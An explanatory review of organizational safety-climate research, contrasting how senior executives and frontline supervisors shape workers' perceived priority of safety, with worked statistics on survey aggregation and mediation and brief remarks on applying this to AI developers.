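# How Senior Executives and Frontline Supervisors Shape Safety Climate, and What This Implies for AI Developers

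## What safety climate is and why it has two levels

Safety climate is staff's shared perception of how much priority safety really has when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed or cost. Researchers have measured it with questionnaires since 1980, in settings including factories, hospitals, mines, transport and energy production. Staff who think safety ranks high tend to work more safely and have fewer accidents. *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017) cites three meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in support of this pattern.

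Suppose a manufacturing plant has a written policy that puts safety first and a rule that workers must cut the power to a machine before they clear a jam. Workers usually follow the rule, but when production falls behind schedule, one supervisor tells the group to clear jams with the power on until the shift has caught up. The policy has not changed, and the executives who signed it may sincerely support it. But the workers in that group have learned that production can take priority over safety, while workers nearby under a stricter supervisor have not. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) uses a simpler example, in which a supervisor has workers disregard certain safety procedures whenever production runs late, to explain how distinct safety climates can form inside one company.

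### The definition

Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion, introduced the term "safety climate" in 1980. According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety in the Indonesian Construction Industry*, managers at the time tended to blame workers for poor safety, and Zohar shifted attention to what management could improve. He defined safety climate as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environments". "Molar" here means concerning the whole rather than its parts. A worker notices the state of the guard rails, the length of the safety briefing and the foreman's mood when someone stops the line, and from these forms one overall judgment of how much working safely matters in the job.

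To test the idea, Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to employees of 20 industrial organizations in Israel. Employees of the same company tended to agree with each other, so their average score could represent the company. Companies with higher averages also had safety programmes that safety inspectors judged more effective. This is a weaker test than injury records would have been, since the same visible signs may impress both inspectors and employees. The score depended most on what workers thought of management's attitude to safety and how relevant they thought safety was to production, so management was central to the concept from the beginning.

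In *Lagged Relationships between a Multilevel Model of Safety Climate and Employee Safety Outcomes*, Heritage (2012) collected the definitions of safety climate in 33 studies published between 2000 and 2011. Most referred to shared perceptions, but the object of those perceptions ranged from "safety conditions" in general to particular policies, procedures and practices. Heritage adopted Zohar's own later definition, in which staff infer the overall priority of safety from what managers actually carry out.

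Under that definition, one worker's private impression is not a climate, because a climate exists only where members of a group or company see things alike. Perceptions also differ from attitudes. "Hard hats are a nuisance" expresses an attitude, while "my supervisor lets us go without hard hats when we are late" describes what happens at work. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) reports a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke in which questionnaires that kept clearly to perceptions tended to predict accidents better than those that did not. Climate is also separate from danger, so a chemical plant can be full of hazards and have an excellent safety climate. Beus and colleagues removed statements like "My job is hazardous" from their pool of survey items, reasoning that how risky a job is reveals little about how much priority anyone gives to safety in it.

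Many authors use "safety culture" and "safety climate" interchangeably, though culture is the broader term. Griffin and Curcuruto use "culture" for the underlying assumptions and values that guide behaviour, many of which staff could not easily put into words, and "climate" for the surface of that culture as staff perceive it at a given moment. Questionnaires can measure climate fairly well, which is why many surveys of "safety culture" in fact measure climate.

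### Why staff judge by conflicts between goals

Statements that safety comes first are common and easy to make. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety*, Zohar contrasts the safety statement on the wall with what workers hear and are evaluated on, which is how much they produce and how fast. Workers sensibly discount the statement because a supervisor's priorities are hard to see while the line runs on schedule. A supervisor who puts safety first and one who puts output first may then behave in exactly the same way, since both have time to cut the power before anyone reaches into the machine. The difference shows only when the line falls behind, so workers learn most about where safety ranks on days when either safety or output has to give way.

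Zohar and Luria argue that safety competes daily with speed in the short run, which is when workers and supervisors make their choices. They allow that the two may not conflict over the long run, since accidents are expensive and a safe plant may well be a productive one.

A safety climate forms from repeated experience rather than a single incident. Zohar and Luria describe employees making sense of a mass of policies, procedures and practices, often inconsistent with each other, by looking for a pattern. If supervisors repeatedly ignore safety problems, or attend to them only when production allows, workers conclude that the company is more likely to reward speed than safe conduct. The pattern has to be clear and stable before a group will converge on that reading, but it does not have to be favourable to safety. If a supervisor waives a safety rule every time production falls behind, the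 group learns that safety ranks below production.

Workers pay attention to enacted priority, which is the priority people show by what they do and reward, not the one they declare. If a company says safety comes first but bases raises on output alone, its enacted priority is output. Workers have good reason to go by the enacted priority. Safe work often takes more time and effort and can be uncomfortable, so working unsafely can be a perfectly rational decision if speed is rewarded, Zohar told Canadian HR Reporter.

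There is some direct evidence that perceptions follow conflicts in this way. Zohar and Luria summarize their 2004 study of army field units, where safety competed with completing the mission. When supervisors resolved a larger share of these conflicts in favour of safety, their soldiers gave higher scores on average (the climate level). When supervisors were more consistent from one situation to the next, their soldiers' scores agreed more closely (the climate strength).

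### Policies, procedures and practices

In 1980 Zohar gave each company a single safety climate score. In the invented plant, such a score would average the strict supervisor's group with the lax supervisor's group and describe neither accurately. From 2000 onwards Zohar, later with Gil Luria, developed a two-level model based on a division of labour.

Executives set policies, which define the company's goals and the means of reaching them, and procedures, which give guidelines for carrying out the policies. Supervisors turn both into practices, the specific directions a group works by on a given day. At the plant, "safety comes first" is a policy and "cut the power before clearing a jam" is a procedure. A practice is what the supervisor tells a worker at a jammed machine twenty minutes before the end of a late shift. Supervisors have some room to decide, which researchers call supervisory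 discretion, if only because no set of procedures covers every situation. Company policy limits that discretion for every supervisor, so Zohar and Luria expect groups in one company to resemble each other more than groups from different companies.

A worker in such a company can have different opinions of top management and the direct supervisor. Organization-level climate is the shared perception of top management's commitment to safety, which researchers average over the whole organization. Group-level climate is the shared perception of the direct supervisor's commitment, which they average over that supervisor's group. Suppose the plant's executives stopped production for a week last year to fit new machine guards. A worker in the lax group could truthfully report that top management takes safety seriously and that the supervisor does not. These judgments are compatible because they concern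 different people and different consequences. Top management's priorities affect annual reviews, pay and transfers, while the supervisor's affect praise, criticism and who gets the good shifts.

Executives, like supervisors, act on their priorities when they approve a budget for guards, set a delivery date or promote the plant manager with the best output figures. The two levels therefore don't divide into what executives say and what supervisors do. Zohar and Luria define organization-level climate by the policies and procedures a company has put in place, and explicitly exclude those it has only announced. A low organization-level score can thus mean that staff have seen executives choose output over safety, whatever their supervisors did.

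### Executives, middle managers and supervisors

Senior executives are the chief executive and the top management team, who set policy, budgets and schedules. They usually appear in survey questions as "top management". A supervisor directs a work group day to day. The role is easy to identify in construction, where *Multilevel Safety Climate and Safety Performance in the Construction Industry* applies the two-level model, because employees work in small groups that each report to an appointed supervisor. At an AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the nearest equivalent of a supervisor is usually a team lead or research manager.

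There is little research on the middle managers between senior executives and frontline supervisors. Zohar suggested that the model could include more levels, since each layer of management has some discretion in how it conveys the priority of safety to the layer below. Heritage noted in 2012 that nobody had yet tested this for middle managers. This research gap hardly matters in a firm with two layers of management, but in a firm with six, the priority of safety could change considerably between the chief executive and the shop floor without showing up in either level's score.

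Studies also differ in which managers they mean. Zohar and Luria mean a company's top management and the frontline supervisors on its shop floor. Heritage compared perceptions of "managers" across nine facilities of an Australian oil and gas organization, which suggests people closer to the head of a site than to the chief executive. Beus and colleagues name "leader safety commitment" as one of seven signs of safety's priority, a label that could fit either level. A finding about "management" may therefore concern top executives in one study and site managers in another, and it is worth checking which before applying it to a different kind of company.

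### Different groups under the same executives

If supervisors affect safety climate separately from executives, groups in one company should differ in climate even though they share the same executives, and those differences should have consequences. Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, tested both predictions in 53 work groups at a single manufacturing company. He wrote a new questionnaire that covered supervisors' safety practices but not company policies and procedures. Members of the same group largely agreed about their supervisor, but the groups differed from one another.

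Zohar measured consequences by counting microaccidents in the company's records for the five months after the survey. He defined these as minor injuries on the job that depended on workers' behaviour and required medical attention. Minor injuries suit this purpose because serious accidents are usually too rare to compare dozens of groups over a few months. Zohar controlled for risk factors of both the groups and the individual workers, so that a group would not look badly supervised just because its work was more dangerous. Climate scores still significantly predicted the injuries.

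The result is stronger because workers answered the survey before the injuries happened, so those injuries cannot have affected their answers. Earlier injuries could have. A group with a bad record may think poorly of its supervisor because of that record, and may keep having accidents for some other reason that the study did not control for. Beus and colleagues, who measured climate in work groups in several organizations, found it associated with incidents the organizations had recorded both before and after the survey. Climate and injuries probably influence each other. Executives may also have caused some of the difference between Zohar's groups by pressing some departments harder than others for output. Even so, a single company-wide score would have hidden group differences that were associated with real injuries, which is reason enough to measure the group level separately.

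Neither of Zohar's two studies can show how the two levels compare. The 1980 study gave each company a single score, which averaged out any differences between supervisors. In the 2000 study, all 53 groups had the same executives, so it could not show the effect of having better or worse ones. Comparing the levels requires data from many groups in many companies, with separate questions about top management and the direct supervisor.

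Whom to study and persuade depends on how much each level influences what staff act on. If supervisors mostly pass along what executives enact, the focus should be on the chief executive. But supervisors under the same executives may handle safety differently, in which case one company can contain several safety climates, and a commitment from the chief executive is weak evidence about any particular team. At an AI developer, the first case would call for studying the chief executive's published promises, and the second for finding out what a research manager does when an unfinished safety test threatens a release date.

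## How researchers measure the two levels separately

Zohar and Luria wrote two questionnaires, one about top management and one about the direct supervisor, and gave both to 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants. Confidentiality mattered because half of the questions asked workers to judge their own boss. Workers answered anonymously in the dining hall or a training room while researchers were present, and managers could not find out who had taken part. The response rate was 88%.

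### Two sets of questions

Sixteen items begin "Top management in this plant..." and sixteen begin "My direct supervisor...". Workers rate each from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Many items on one scale have a rough counterpart on the other, but the wording differs because executives and supervisors can influence safety in different ways.

| Top management in this plant... | My direct supervisor... |
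|---|---|
| Provides all the equipment needed to do the job safely | Makes sure we receive all the equipment needed to do the job safely |
| Is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule | Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule |
| Insists on thorough and regular safety audits and inspections | Frequently checks to see if we are all obeying the safety rules |
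| Listens carefully to workers' ideas about improving safety | Discusses how to improve safety with us |
| Considers a person's safety behavior when moving–promoting people | Says a "good word" to workers who pay special attention to safety |

Some items for one level have no counterpart at the other. Only top management can consider safety "when setting production speed and schedules", and an item about the end of the shift, when people want to go home, fits only the supervisor, who is there at the time.

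The average of the sixteen answers is the worker's score on that scale. Zohar and Luria began with 27 items per scale, covering monitoring, teaching and informing. Workers who rated their managers highly on one of these themes tended to rate them highly on the others too, so Zohar and Luria shortened each scale and kept a single score.

The supervisor scale is more demanding than the top-management scale. By a rough count, five of its items name something that competes with safety (work pressure, falling behind, fatigue, the end of the shift and discomfort), compared with three of the top-management items (the schedule, cost and production speed). This difference may explain why top management averaged 3.69 and supervisors 3.37 in the 2005 study, so the gap doesn't show that executives cared more about safety.

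Both scales also contain a few items about talk, such as whether top management regularly holds safety-awareness events. These items fit poorly with Zohar and Luria's own definition, which excludes policies that a company has only announced. Executives who talked a lot about safety but did little for it could gain some points from them, but not many, because each scale has sixteen items.

### Whom an item is about, and whose answers go into the average

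The referent of a survey item is the person or body the item is about. The unit of averaging is the set of people whose answers researchers average into one score. People often confuse the two because they usually go together, as in the definitions of organization-level and group-level climate.

Researchers can also average each set of items at the other level, but the results mean something different. In the invented plant, averaging the supervisor items over everyone would hide the difference between the strict supervisor and the lax one. Averaging the top-management items within the lax supervisor's group would show how that group sees the executives, which may differ from how the strict supervisor's group sees them.

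A study can ask about supervisors without measuring a group. Cheung, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Group-level Safety Climate in Construction*, surveyed 280 construction professionals at one large US contractor. They called the supervisor score "group-level safety climate" but analysed individual scores rather than work-group averages. Their finding that organization-level climate raises group-level climate therefore rests on the tendency of individuals who rated top management highly to rate their supervisors highly too. Since everyone worked for the same contractor, differences in their ratings of top management mostly reflect different opinions of the same executives, so the study can't show how better executives would affect a work group.

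Researchers can justifiably average group members' answers only under certain conditions. Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, distinguish properties that team members are supposed to experience alike, such as team climate, from properties that a researcher computes from differences between members, such as age diversity. Only the first kind requires members to agree. If half of a group calls the supervisor strict and the other half calls the same supervisor lax, an average of "moderately strict" may describe nobody's experience. Such disagreement is not necessarily error. Nijstad and colleagues note that leaders often treat some members differently from others, and a supervisor who enforces rules only on new recruits would produce this kind of split.

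### Agreement within a group

The usual index of agreement is rwg, which compares the spread of answers within a group to the spread that random answers would produce:

rwg = 1 − (variance of answers within the group ÷ variance expected from random answers)

On a five-point item, random answers spread evenly over the options have a variance of 2. Suppose five workers answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. The variance of their answers is 0.5, so rwg is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If they answer 1, 5, 3, 5 and 1, the variance is 4 and rwg is 1 − 4/2 = −1. Researchers usually record negative values as zero. By convention, an rwg of 0.70 or more counts as good agreement.

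That convention is weaker than it looks when a scale has many items. For a scale of J items with average agreement r per item, researchers commonly report

rwg(j) = J·r ÷ (J·r + 1 − r)

which rises with the number of items even if people agree no better on any of them. Bliese, in *Multilevel Models in R*, a manual for a statistics program, gives an example with eleven questions about leadership. Average agreement was 0.43 by a measure that does not grow with the number of items and 0.89 by rwg(j). Zohar and Luria report median values of 0.80 for work groups and 0.84 for plants. If they used this formula with all sixteen items and the usual benchmark for random answers, average agreement per item was only about 0.20 and 0.25.

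Group size also matters, because a small team can really agree without providing enough answers to demonstrate it. Bliese explains that with a single five-point item, a group of three must agree perfectly before a researcher can rule out chance at the usual 95% level. A group of ten needs an rwg of about 0.53, and a group of 150 needs only 0.12.

Agreement can also be a finding rather than a precondition. Zohar and Luria measure climate strength with the standard deviation, the typical distance of a member's score from the unit's average:

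climate strength = −(standard deviation of members' scores within the unit)

The minus sign makes a higher number mean closer agreement. They preferred this to rwg partly because nobody knows what random answers would really look like, as people tend to use only part of a five-point scale. Climate variability uses the same statistic on the groups' averages:

climate variability = standard deviation of the groups' average scores within one company

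Suppose a plant has three groups that average 4.4, 3.4 and 2.4, and that members of each group answer almost identically. Each group has a strong climate, but the plant has high variability because the standard deviation of its group averages is 1.0. In Zohar and Luria's plants, the standard deviation averaged 0.88 among members of a group and 0.60 among the groups of a plant. With about ten answers per group, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 0.28 among the group averages, so most of the difference between groups was probably real.

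### Differences between groups

High agreement isn't enough to show that a questionnaire measures anything about supervisors. If every worker in a company gives every supervisor a 4, agreement is perfect in each group, but knowing a worker's group tells the researcher nothing. The first intraclass correlation, ICC(1), covers this by measuring how much of the variation in individual answers goes with group membership:

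ICC(1) = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

An ICC(1) of 0.17 means that group membership accounts for 17% of the variation between individuals. That is in line with the typical values Bliese, Maltarich and Hendricks (2017) give in *Back to Basics with Mixed-Effects Models* for perceptions of leadership (0.15 or more), and higher than those for well-being (below 0.05). Since rwg and ICC(1) can conflict, *On the usefulness of the ICC(1) and rWG index* (2010) recommends relying mainly on ICC(1) when deciding whether to average.

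The second intraclass correlation, ICC(2), measures how reliable the group averages are, meaning how far they would come out the same if the researcher could ask a comparable set of people again. Bliese and colleagues explain it with people guessing the temperature of a room. One person's guess is a poor thermometer, but the average of ten guesses is much better, and the average of a hundred is very good. For groups of k respondents,

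ICC(2) = k·ICC(1) ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·ICC(1))

With an ICC(1) of 0.17, the reliability of a group's average score is about 0.51 for five respondents, 0.67 for ten and 0.80 for twenty. At five respondents, roughly half of the variation between group averages is noise.

Noise of this kind makes relationships look weaker than they are. Bliese and colleagues simulated groups whose true scores on two measures were perfectly correlated, with an ICC(1) of about 0.15. The observed group averages correlated at 0.24 with two people per group, 0.61 with ten and 0.94 with a hundred. A study of small teams can therefore find a weak link between supervisors and behaviour when the real link is strong. The same problem affects any comparison of levels, because a company average usually rests on many more answers than a group average, so noise weakens its correlations less.

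### The figures in the 2005 study do not fit together

Readers can also use the formula to check published figures. An example in Bliese's manual, with an ICC(1) of 0.17, about 55 people per group and an ICC(2) of 0.92, matches the formula. Zohar and Luria's figures do not fit the formula.

| | Supervisor scale, by work group | Top-management scale, by plant |
|---|---|---|
| Average respondents per unit | about 10 | about 110 |
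| Reported ICC(1) | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Reported ICC(2) | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| ICC(2) by the formula, from the reported ICC(1) | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ICC(1) implied by the reported F ratio | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The reported ICC(1) and ICC(2) values are consistent with each other only if the work groups had about 20 respondents each instead of 10, and the plants about 12 instead of 110. Unequal group sizes probably do not explain the mismatch, because correcting for them normally lowers the group size used in the formula, and the work groups would need a higher one.

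The last row of the table uses the F ratio, which Zohar and Luria also report and which compares variation between units with variation within them. ICC(2) equals 1 − 1/F, so their F ratios of 4.97 and 4.39 give the reported values of 0.80 and 0.77. But the same F ratios imply ICC(1) values quite different from the ones they printed.

Zohar and Luria do not explain how they calculated ICC(1), so a reader can't tell whether they used another method, used different data or made an error. Differences between plants could account for 22% of the variation in workers' opinions of top management, or for only 3%. If the figure is 3%, workers at the same plant hardly resembled each other in their opinions of executives, and the plant averages were reliable only because so many people answered. The study's main tests use the averages, which do not depend on ICC(1), but 0.17 and 0.22 are not reliable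 evidence that plants shape perceptions about as much as work groups do.

### Whether workers can tell their boss from the company

A worker who has just been passed over for promotion may give both the supervisor and top management low scores, regardless of what either has done about safety. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences specific judgments. It is one source of same-respondent bias. This bias arises when one person supplies both scores and something about that person, such as a bad mood, a wish to please or a habit of ticking 4, raises or lowers both.

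People seem to distinguish between top management and their supervisors, though imperfectly. At the contractor that Cheung and colleagues studied, individuals' ratings of the two correlated at 0.57, and they cite a study of truck drivers that also found a strong relationship. Cheung and colleagues found that the items on each scale had more in common with each other than the two scales had between them, so the scales were not simply two versions of one question. They also measured social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, and adjusting for it barely changed how well the items represented their scales. However, this check covers only one source of bias, and it would not detect someone who rates both levels poorly because they are sincerely fed up with the employer. Zohar and Luria analysed the structure of each scale separately and do not report a test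 of all 32 items together.

Averaging scores within each group removes part of the bias, because one member's bad mood tends to cancel out another's good one. Suppose that 20% of the variation in each score comes from real differences between groups, 40% from each person's general feeling about the employer, and 40% from chance, and that the real group differences on the two scores correlate at 0.2. The two scores will then correlate at 0.44 among individuals, almost entirely because of the general feeling. The correlation falls to 0.29 among averages of ten people and approaches 0.2 as groups get larger. A correlation calculated from individual scores can therefore greatly overstate how closely supervisors follow their executives.

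The correlation can also be higher among group averages than among individuals. In the simulation by Bliese and colleagues, where different people supplied the two measures, it was 0.15 among individuals and 0.61 among averages of ten. There was no shared mood to cancel, so averaging removed only the noise that had hidden a real relationship. Which correlation is higher depends on whether one person's errors on the two scales are related.

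Zohar and Luria's two scores correlated at 0.41 after averaging, lower than the 0.57 among Cheung and colleagues' individuals. We would expect this gap from a halo effect, but the studies also differ in industry and workforce. In addition, the 0.41 comes from pairing each group's score with a single score for its whole plant. Because groups in the same plant share that plant score, it can't account for any of the differences between them, and this alone lowers the correlation.

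Averaging a group's ratings doesn't remove the effect of feelings the whole group shares. If a popular supervisor makes every member think better of the company, the group's average rating of top management rises too. A researcher can reduce this problem by having some members rate the supervisor and others rate top management, or by taking the top-management score from the rest of the company. Even then, news that upsets everyone, such as layoffs, could lower both scores.

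### Individual answers and group averages in a larger validation

Beus and colleagues tested whether a safety climate questionnaire measures the same thing in individual responses as in group averages. The questionnaire's 30 items cover the supervisor and the work group but not top management, so the test supports measuring group-level climate but doesn't show that workers can distinguish it from organization-level climate.

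The main data came from 1,249 employees in 186 work groups at a Chilean mining company, a US refinery and a US petrochemical company. The survey items fell into seven related topics, such as training and rewards, and a single overall judgment of safety's priority accounted for what the topics had in common. This structure fit the individual answers well and the group averages acceptably. ICC(1) was 0.22 and ICC(2) was 0.65, the value the formula gives for groups of about 6.7 people.

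The wording of a questionnaire affects these figures. At the petrochemical company, employees also completed Zohar's ten-item supervisor scale from 2000. Group membership accounted for 20% of the variation in answers to the new questionnaire and 13% for the old one, even though the employees and supervisors were the same. A low ICC(1) can therefore result from questions that don't distinguish well between supervisors, as well as from supervisors being similar.

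Beus and colleagues expected safety climate to be more strongly related to safety incidents among groups than among individuals. They estimated that the relationship was 1.85 times as strong among groups, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with no difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Beus and others found a similar ratio for injuries, with correlations of −0.29 for groups and −0.16 for individuals, so the relationship may well be stronger among groups.

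Their results also show how much the correlation between climate and behaviour can depend on who supplies the data. When employees rated both the climate and their group's safety behaviour in the same survey, the two correlated at 0.70 among individuals and 0.80 among group averages. Beus and colleagues considered these figures suspiciously high and attributed them partly to similar wording, identical answer options and employees answering both sets of questions in one sitting. Zohar and Luria sent trained observers to record behaviour and found that it correlated at 0.38 with group-level climate.

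## How executive priorities reach workers through their supervisors

Zohar and Luria's observers found that groups worked more safely if they thought their supervisor was committed to safety. If supervisors get their priorities mostly from executives, a chief executive can change how people work without meeting them. Zohar and Luria turned this idea into a mediation model, in which one factor affects an outcome by changing a second factor. In their model, organization-level climate affects group-level climate, which affects how safely people work.

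### From policy to behaviour

Company policies and procedures show supervisors what the people above them want. Workers then learn from their supervisor's daily practice what happens to people who work safely and to people who work fast, and they act accordingly.

Suppose the executives of the invented plant start counting safety in the supervisors' own reviews. The lax supervisor wants a good review, so he stops telling people to clear jams with the power on and starts praising those who stop the machine. After a few weeks, the group routinely cuts the power before clearing a jam. The executives caused the change, but the workers responded to their supervisor and may not know that his reviews changed.

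The chain can transmit a low priority just as well, if company policy rewards output and supervisors mainly praise speed.

### Why daily praise should outweigh the annual review

Executives also affect workers more directly, through raises, reviews and transfers. Zohar and Luria still expect workers to respond more to their supervisor, who reacts more often and more quickly. Someone who works 220 shifts a year might hear from the supervisor on most of them but gets only one review. The worker also can't easily tell how much a careful decision in March contributed to a raise in December.

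The argument relies on decision-making research showing that people tend to give immediate outcomes more weight than those that arrive weeks or months later (melioration bias), and the latest outcomes more weight than the whole record (recency bias). Both biases can lead people to make choices that leave them worse off in the long run. A worker might reach into a running machine to avoid irritating the supervisor today, even if careful work would eventually earn a better raise. Task assignments can influence workers in the same way, since a worker who stops the line on Monday and gets the worst job on Tuesday will probably connect the two.

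Zohar and Luria also cite meta-analyses by Stajkovic and Luthans, which found that attention and recognition from superiors motivated people at least as much as the later formal rewards they signalled. Praise may therefore motivate workers partly because they take it as a hint of how their next review will go. If executives stopped rewarding safety, a supervisor's praise for it might lose some of its effect.

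The study did not record how often supervisors praised or criticized anyone. It can test whether executives' priorities reach workers through supervisors, but not whether the frequency and immediacy of supervisors' feedback explain why.

### The test in 36 plants

Both climate scores came from the survey of 3,952 workers in 401 groups, at 36 small or medium-sized plants that made metal, food, plastic or chemical products. Over the next three months, trained observers visited each group seven times at random moments with a checklist of nine kinds of behaviour, such as handling machines and wearing protective equipment. A group's behaviour score was the percentage of observed behaviour that was safe, and the average score was 66%.

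A senior safety inspector independently rated behaviour at each plant, and these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the observers' plant averages. The inspector also rated how dangerous each plant's technology and materials were. Zohar and Luria held this risk rating constant throughout, so that differences in danger between plants would not distort the results.

They then used a common three-step procedure, which requires that organization-level climate predicts behaviour, that it predicts group-level climate, and that its effect on behaviour shrinks or disappears once group-level climate is added to the model.

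| Step | Predictor | Outcome | F statistic | Variance explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organization-level climate | Safe behaviour | 12.7 | 5% |
| 2 | Organization-level climate | Group-level climate | 41.1 | 16% |
| 3 | Organization-level climate | Safe behaviour | 2.56 (not significant) | 19% (both climates together) |
| 3 | Group-level climate | Safe behaviour | 44.3 | |

All three conditions held. Workers in plants with more committed executives behaved more safely, but this advantage largely disappeared among groups that rated their supervisors equally. Zohar and Luria concluded that group-level climate fully mediated the effect.

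The jump from 5% to 19% exaggerates the difference between executives and supervisors, because only the supervisor score can account for differences between groups in the same plant.

### How much of the effect passes through supervisors

The published correlations give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Organization-level climate correlated at 0.41 with group-level climate and at 0.20 with safe behaviour, and group-level climate correlated at 0.38 with safe behaviour. In standardized units, the paths are:

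executives to supervisors = 0.41

supervisors to behaviour, at equal organization-level climate = (0.38 − 0.41 × 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.36

indirect effect, through supervisors = 0.41 × 0.36 ≈ 0.15

direct effect = (0.20 − 0.41 × 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.05

total effect = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20

About three-quarters of the total effect passes through supervisors. The standard deviation of safe behaviour was 12.9 percentage points, so a plant whose executives scored one standard deviation higher would have about 2.6 points more safe behaviour. Roughly 1.9 of those points would come through supervisors.

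This calculation leaves out the risk rating and ignores the fact that groups in the same plant share executives. For questions about executives, the effective sample size is therefore closer to the 36 plants than to the 401 groups. Even if all 401 groups were independent, the direct effect of 0.05 would have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, and sharing executives probably makes it wider. The data are compatible with no direct effect and with one as large as the indirect effect.

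### Why "fully mediated" does not mean that executives do not matter

If mediation is full, executives still have their whole effect of 0.20, and all of it reaches workers through supervisors. The third step leaves this effect out because it compares groups whose supervisors score equally, which removes whatever the executives did to make those supervisors better or worse. Its result therefore does not show that only supervisors matter.

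Organization-level climate accounted for 16% of the variance in group scores in the second step, which is more than half of what company-wide causes of any kind could explain. Group scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 across all plants and 0.60 within the average plant, so roughly 70 to 75% of the variance lay between groups that had the same executives. That left only 25 to 30% for company-wide causes. Some of the 16% may come from workers rating both levels in the same sitting.

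The choice of plants may also have hidden some of the executives' influence. Zohar and Luria studied plants that belonged to a manufacturers' association and whose management agreed to take part. Executives who cared least about safety may have declined, and that narrower range would make differences between executives look less important.

An executive who wants safer work should therefore consider what supervisors learn from company decisions. If the model is right, a safety campaign that workers see but supervisors ignore would change little.

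### Weak points in the test

The observers recorded behaviour after the survey, which helps show that climate comes before behaviour. But workers rated executives and supervisors at the same time, so the data don't show that the executives' priorities came before the supervisors'. A supervisor who takes safety seriously might also improve the group's opinion of top management.

The three-step procedure cannot rule out that supervisors shape both how people behave and what they think of the executives, while the executives influence neither. Organization-level climate would then still correlate with behaviour, and the correlation would still disappear once group-level climate was held constant. Under either this explanation or full mediation, the expected correlation between organization-level climate and behaviour is 0.41 × 0.38 ≈ 0.16, reasonably close to the observed 0.20. Each plant's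 score averaged the responses of about 110 workers from eleven groups, so a single supervisor could hardly have changed it. But good supervisors throughout a plant could have led workers to rate its executives more highly than they deserved.

Other causes could have affected all three measurements. Too many orders might lead executives to set tight schedules, supervisors to disregard rules and workers to hurry. A capable plant manager might improve supervision and reassure workers about the whole company. The risk rating doesn't account for such causes because it covers only technical hazards.

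The study also has no direct evidence about the link between executives and supervisors, because only workers filled out its questionnaires. In the example of the new reviews, the executives change the supervisor's behaviour without the workers knowing, so a questionnaire given only to workers could miss the executives' influence. Zohar and Luria suggest that future researchers also ask supervisors what the managers above them prioritize.

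Two of the problems are statistical. The procedure treats the loss of significance as a sign that the direct effect has disappeared, but an effect can also lose significance because there are too few plants to detect it. Also, since most variation in group-level climate lay within plants, the estimated effect of supervisors on behaviour comes mainly from differences between supervisors under the same executives. Differences that executives cause may have a larger or smaller effect.

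Noise in the group scores, on the other hand, probably made full mediation harder to find. When a study measures the middle factor imperfectly, some of the effect that passes through it shows up as direct. Adjusting the correlations for the reported reliability of 0.80 reduces the direct effect from 0.05 to about 0.01. If executives do influence supervisors, the evidence for an important path through them is fairly good, but the study assumes rather than shows that influence runs in that direction.

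### Evidence from other workplaces

Zohar and Luria cite two earlier studies by Simard and Marchand (1995, 1997) that found a similar pattern. Supervisors' safety practices were the main predictor of safe behaviour, and top management's commitment added little. We would expect this if executives influence workers through supervisors, but also if executives have no influence at all. To distinguish between these explanations, a study has to show whether executives affect supervisors.

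Heritage tried to reproduce the whole chain at the Australian oil and gas organization, with facility managers in place of top executives. Workers also reported their own injuries and near misses, which are incidents that could have caused an injury but did not. A model in which managers affected these outcomes only through supervisors and co-workers fitted the first year's data better than one in which managers also affected each outcome directly. Groups that rated their managers highly also tended to rate their supervisors highly.

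However, support for full mediation was mixed. The fit improved again when Heritage added a direct path from managers to near misses only. That path was significant in one of two further checks. These models also used each work group's average rating of managers, because there were too few facilities to use facility averages, so any shared feeling in a group could affect both scores. A separate three-step test used facility averages from only 11 facilities and did not fully support mediation.

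Results from construction fit less well with the idea that top management influences workers only through supervisors. *Multilevel Safety Climate and Safety Performance in the Construction Industry* is based on 1,030 questionnaires from workers at six sites in Vietnam. Top management's estimated effect on safe behaviour was 0.325 directly and 0.091 through supervisors, so only about 22% of the two combined passed through supervisors. The indirect effect through co-workers' care and communication was larger, at 0.243.

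Same-respondent bias probably inflates the estimated direct effect, because the same workers rated top management, their supervisor and their own behaviour in one survey, and the researchers did not average the answers by group. The researchers note that construction workers may hardly ever see top management, which makes such a large direct influence surprising.

Part of the executives' direct effect on workers' behaviour could still be real. One of the behaviour items was "I use all the necessary safety equipment to do my job". Workers can't wear harnesses that the company hasn't bought, so executives who pay for equipment may affect answers to this item whatever the supervisor does. Executives can also influence engineering safeguards, which Zohar and Luria measured separately from behaviour.

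### What the combined studies can say about the two levels

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 90 studies and found that "group-level" safety climate correlated at −0.39 with accidents and injuries, compared with −0.14 for individual perceptions. "Group-level" here means that scores were averaged over a work group or a whole organization, whether the questions were about supervisors, executives or something else. The correlation with accidents was almost the same for averages over work groups (−0.38) and over organizations (−0.39). The difference between group-level and individual results therefore doesn't show that supervisors are especially important, or who influences whom.

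Other results in the same meta-analysis do separate the managers that the questions were about.

| Correlation, corrected for measurement noise | Management commitment | Supervisor support |
|---|---|---|
| With safe behaviour, individual scores | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| With accidents and injuries, individual scores | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| With accidents and injuries, averaged scores | −0.36 | −0.24 |

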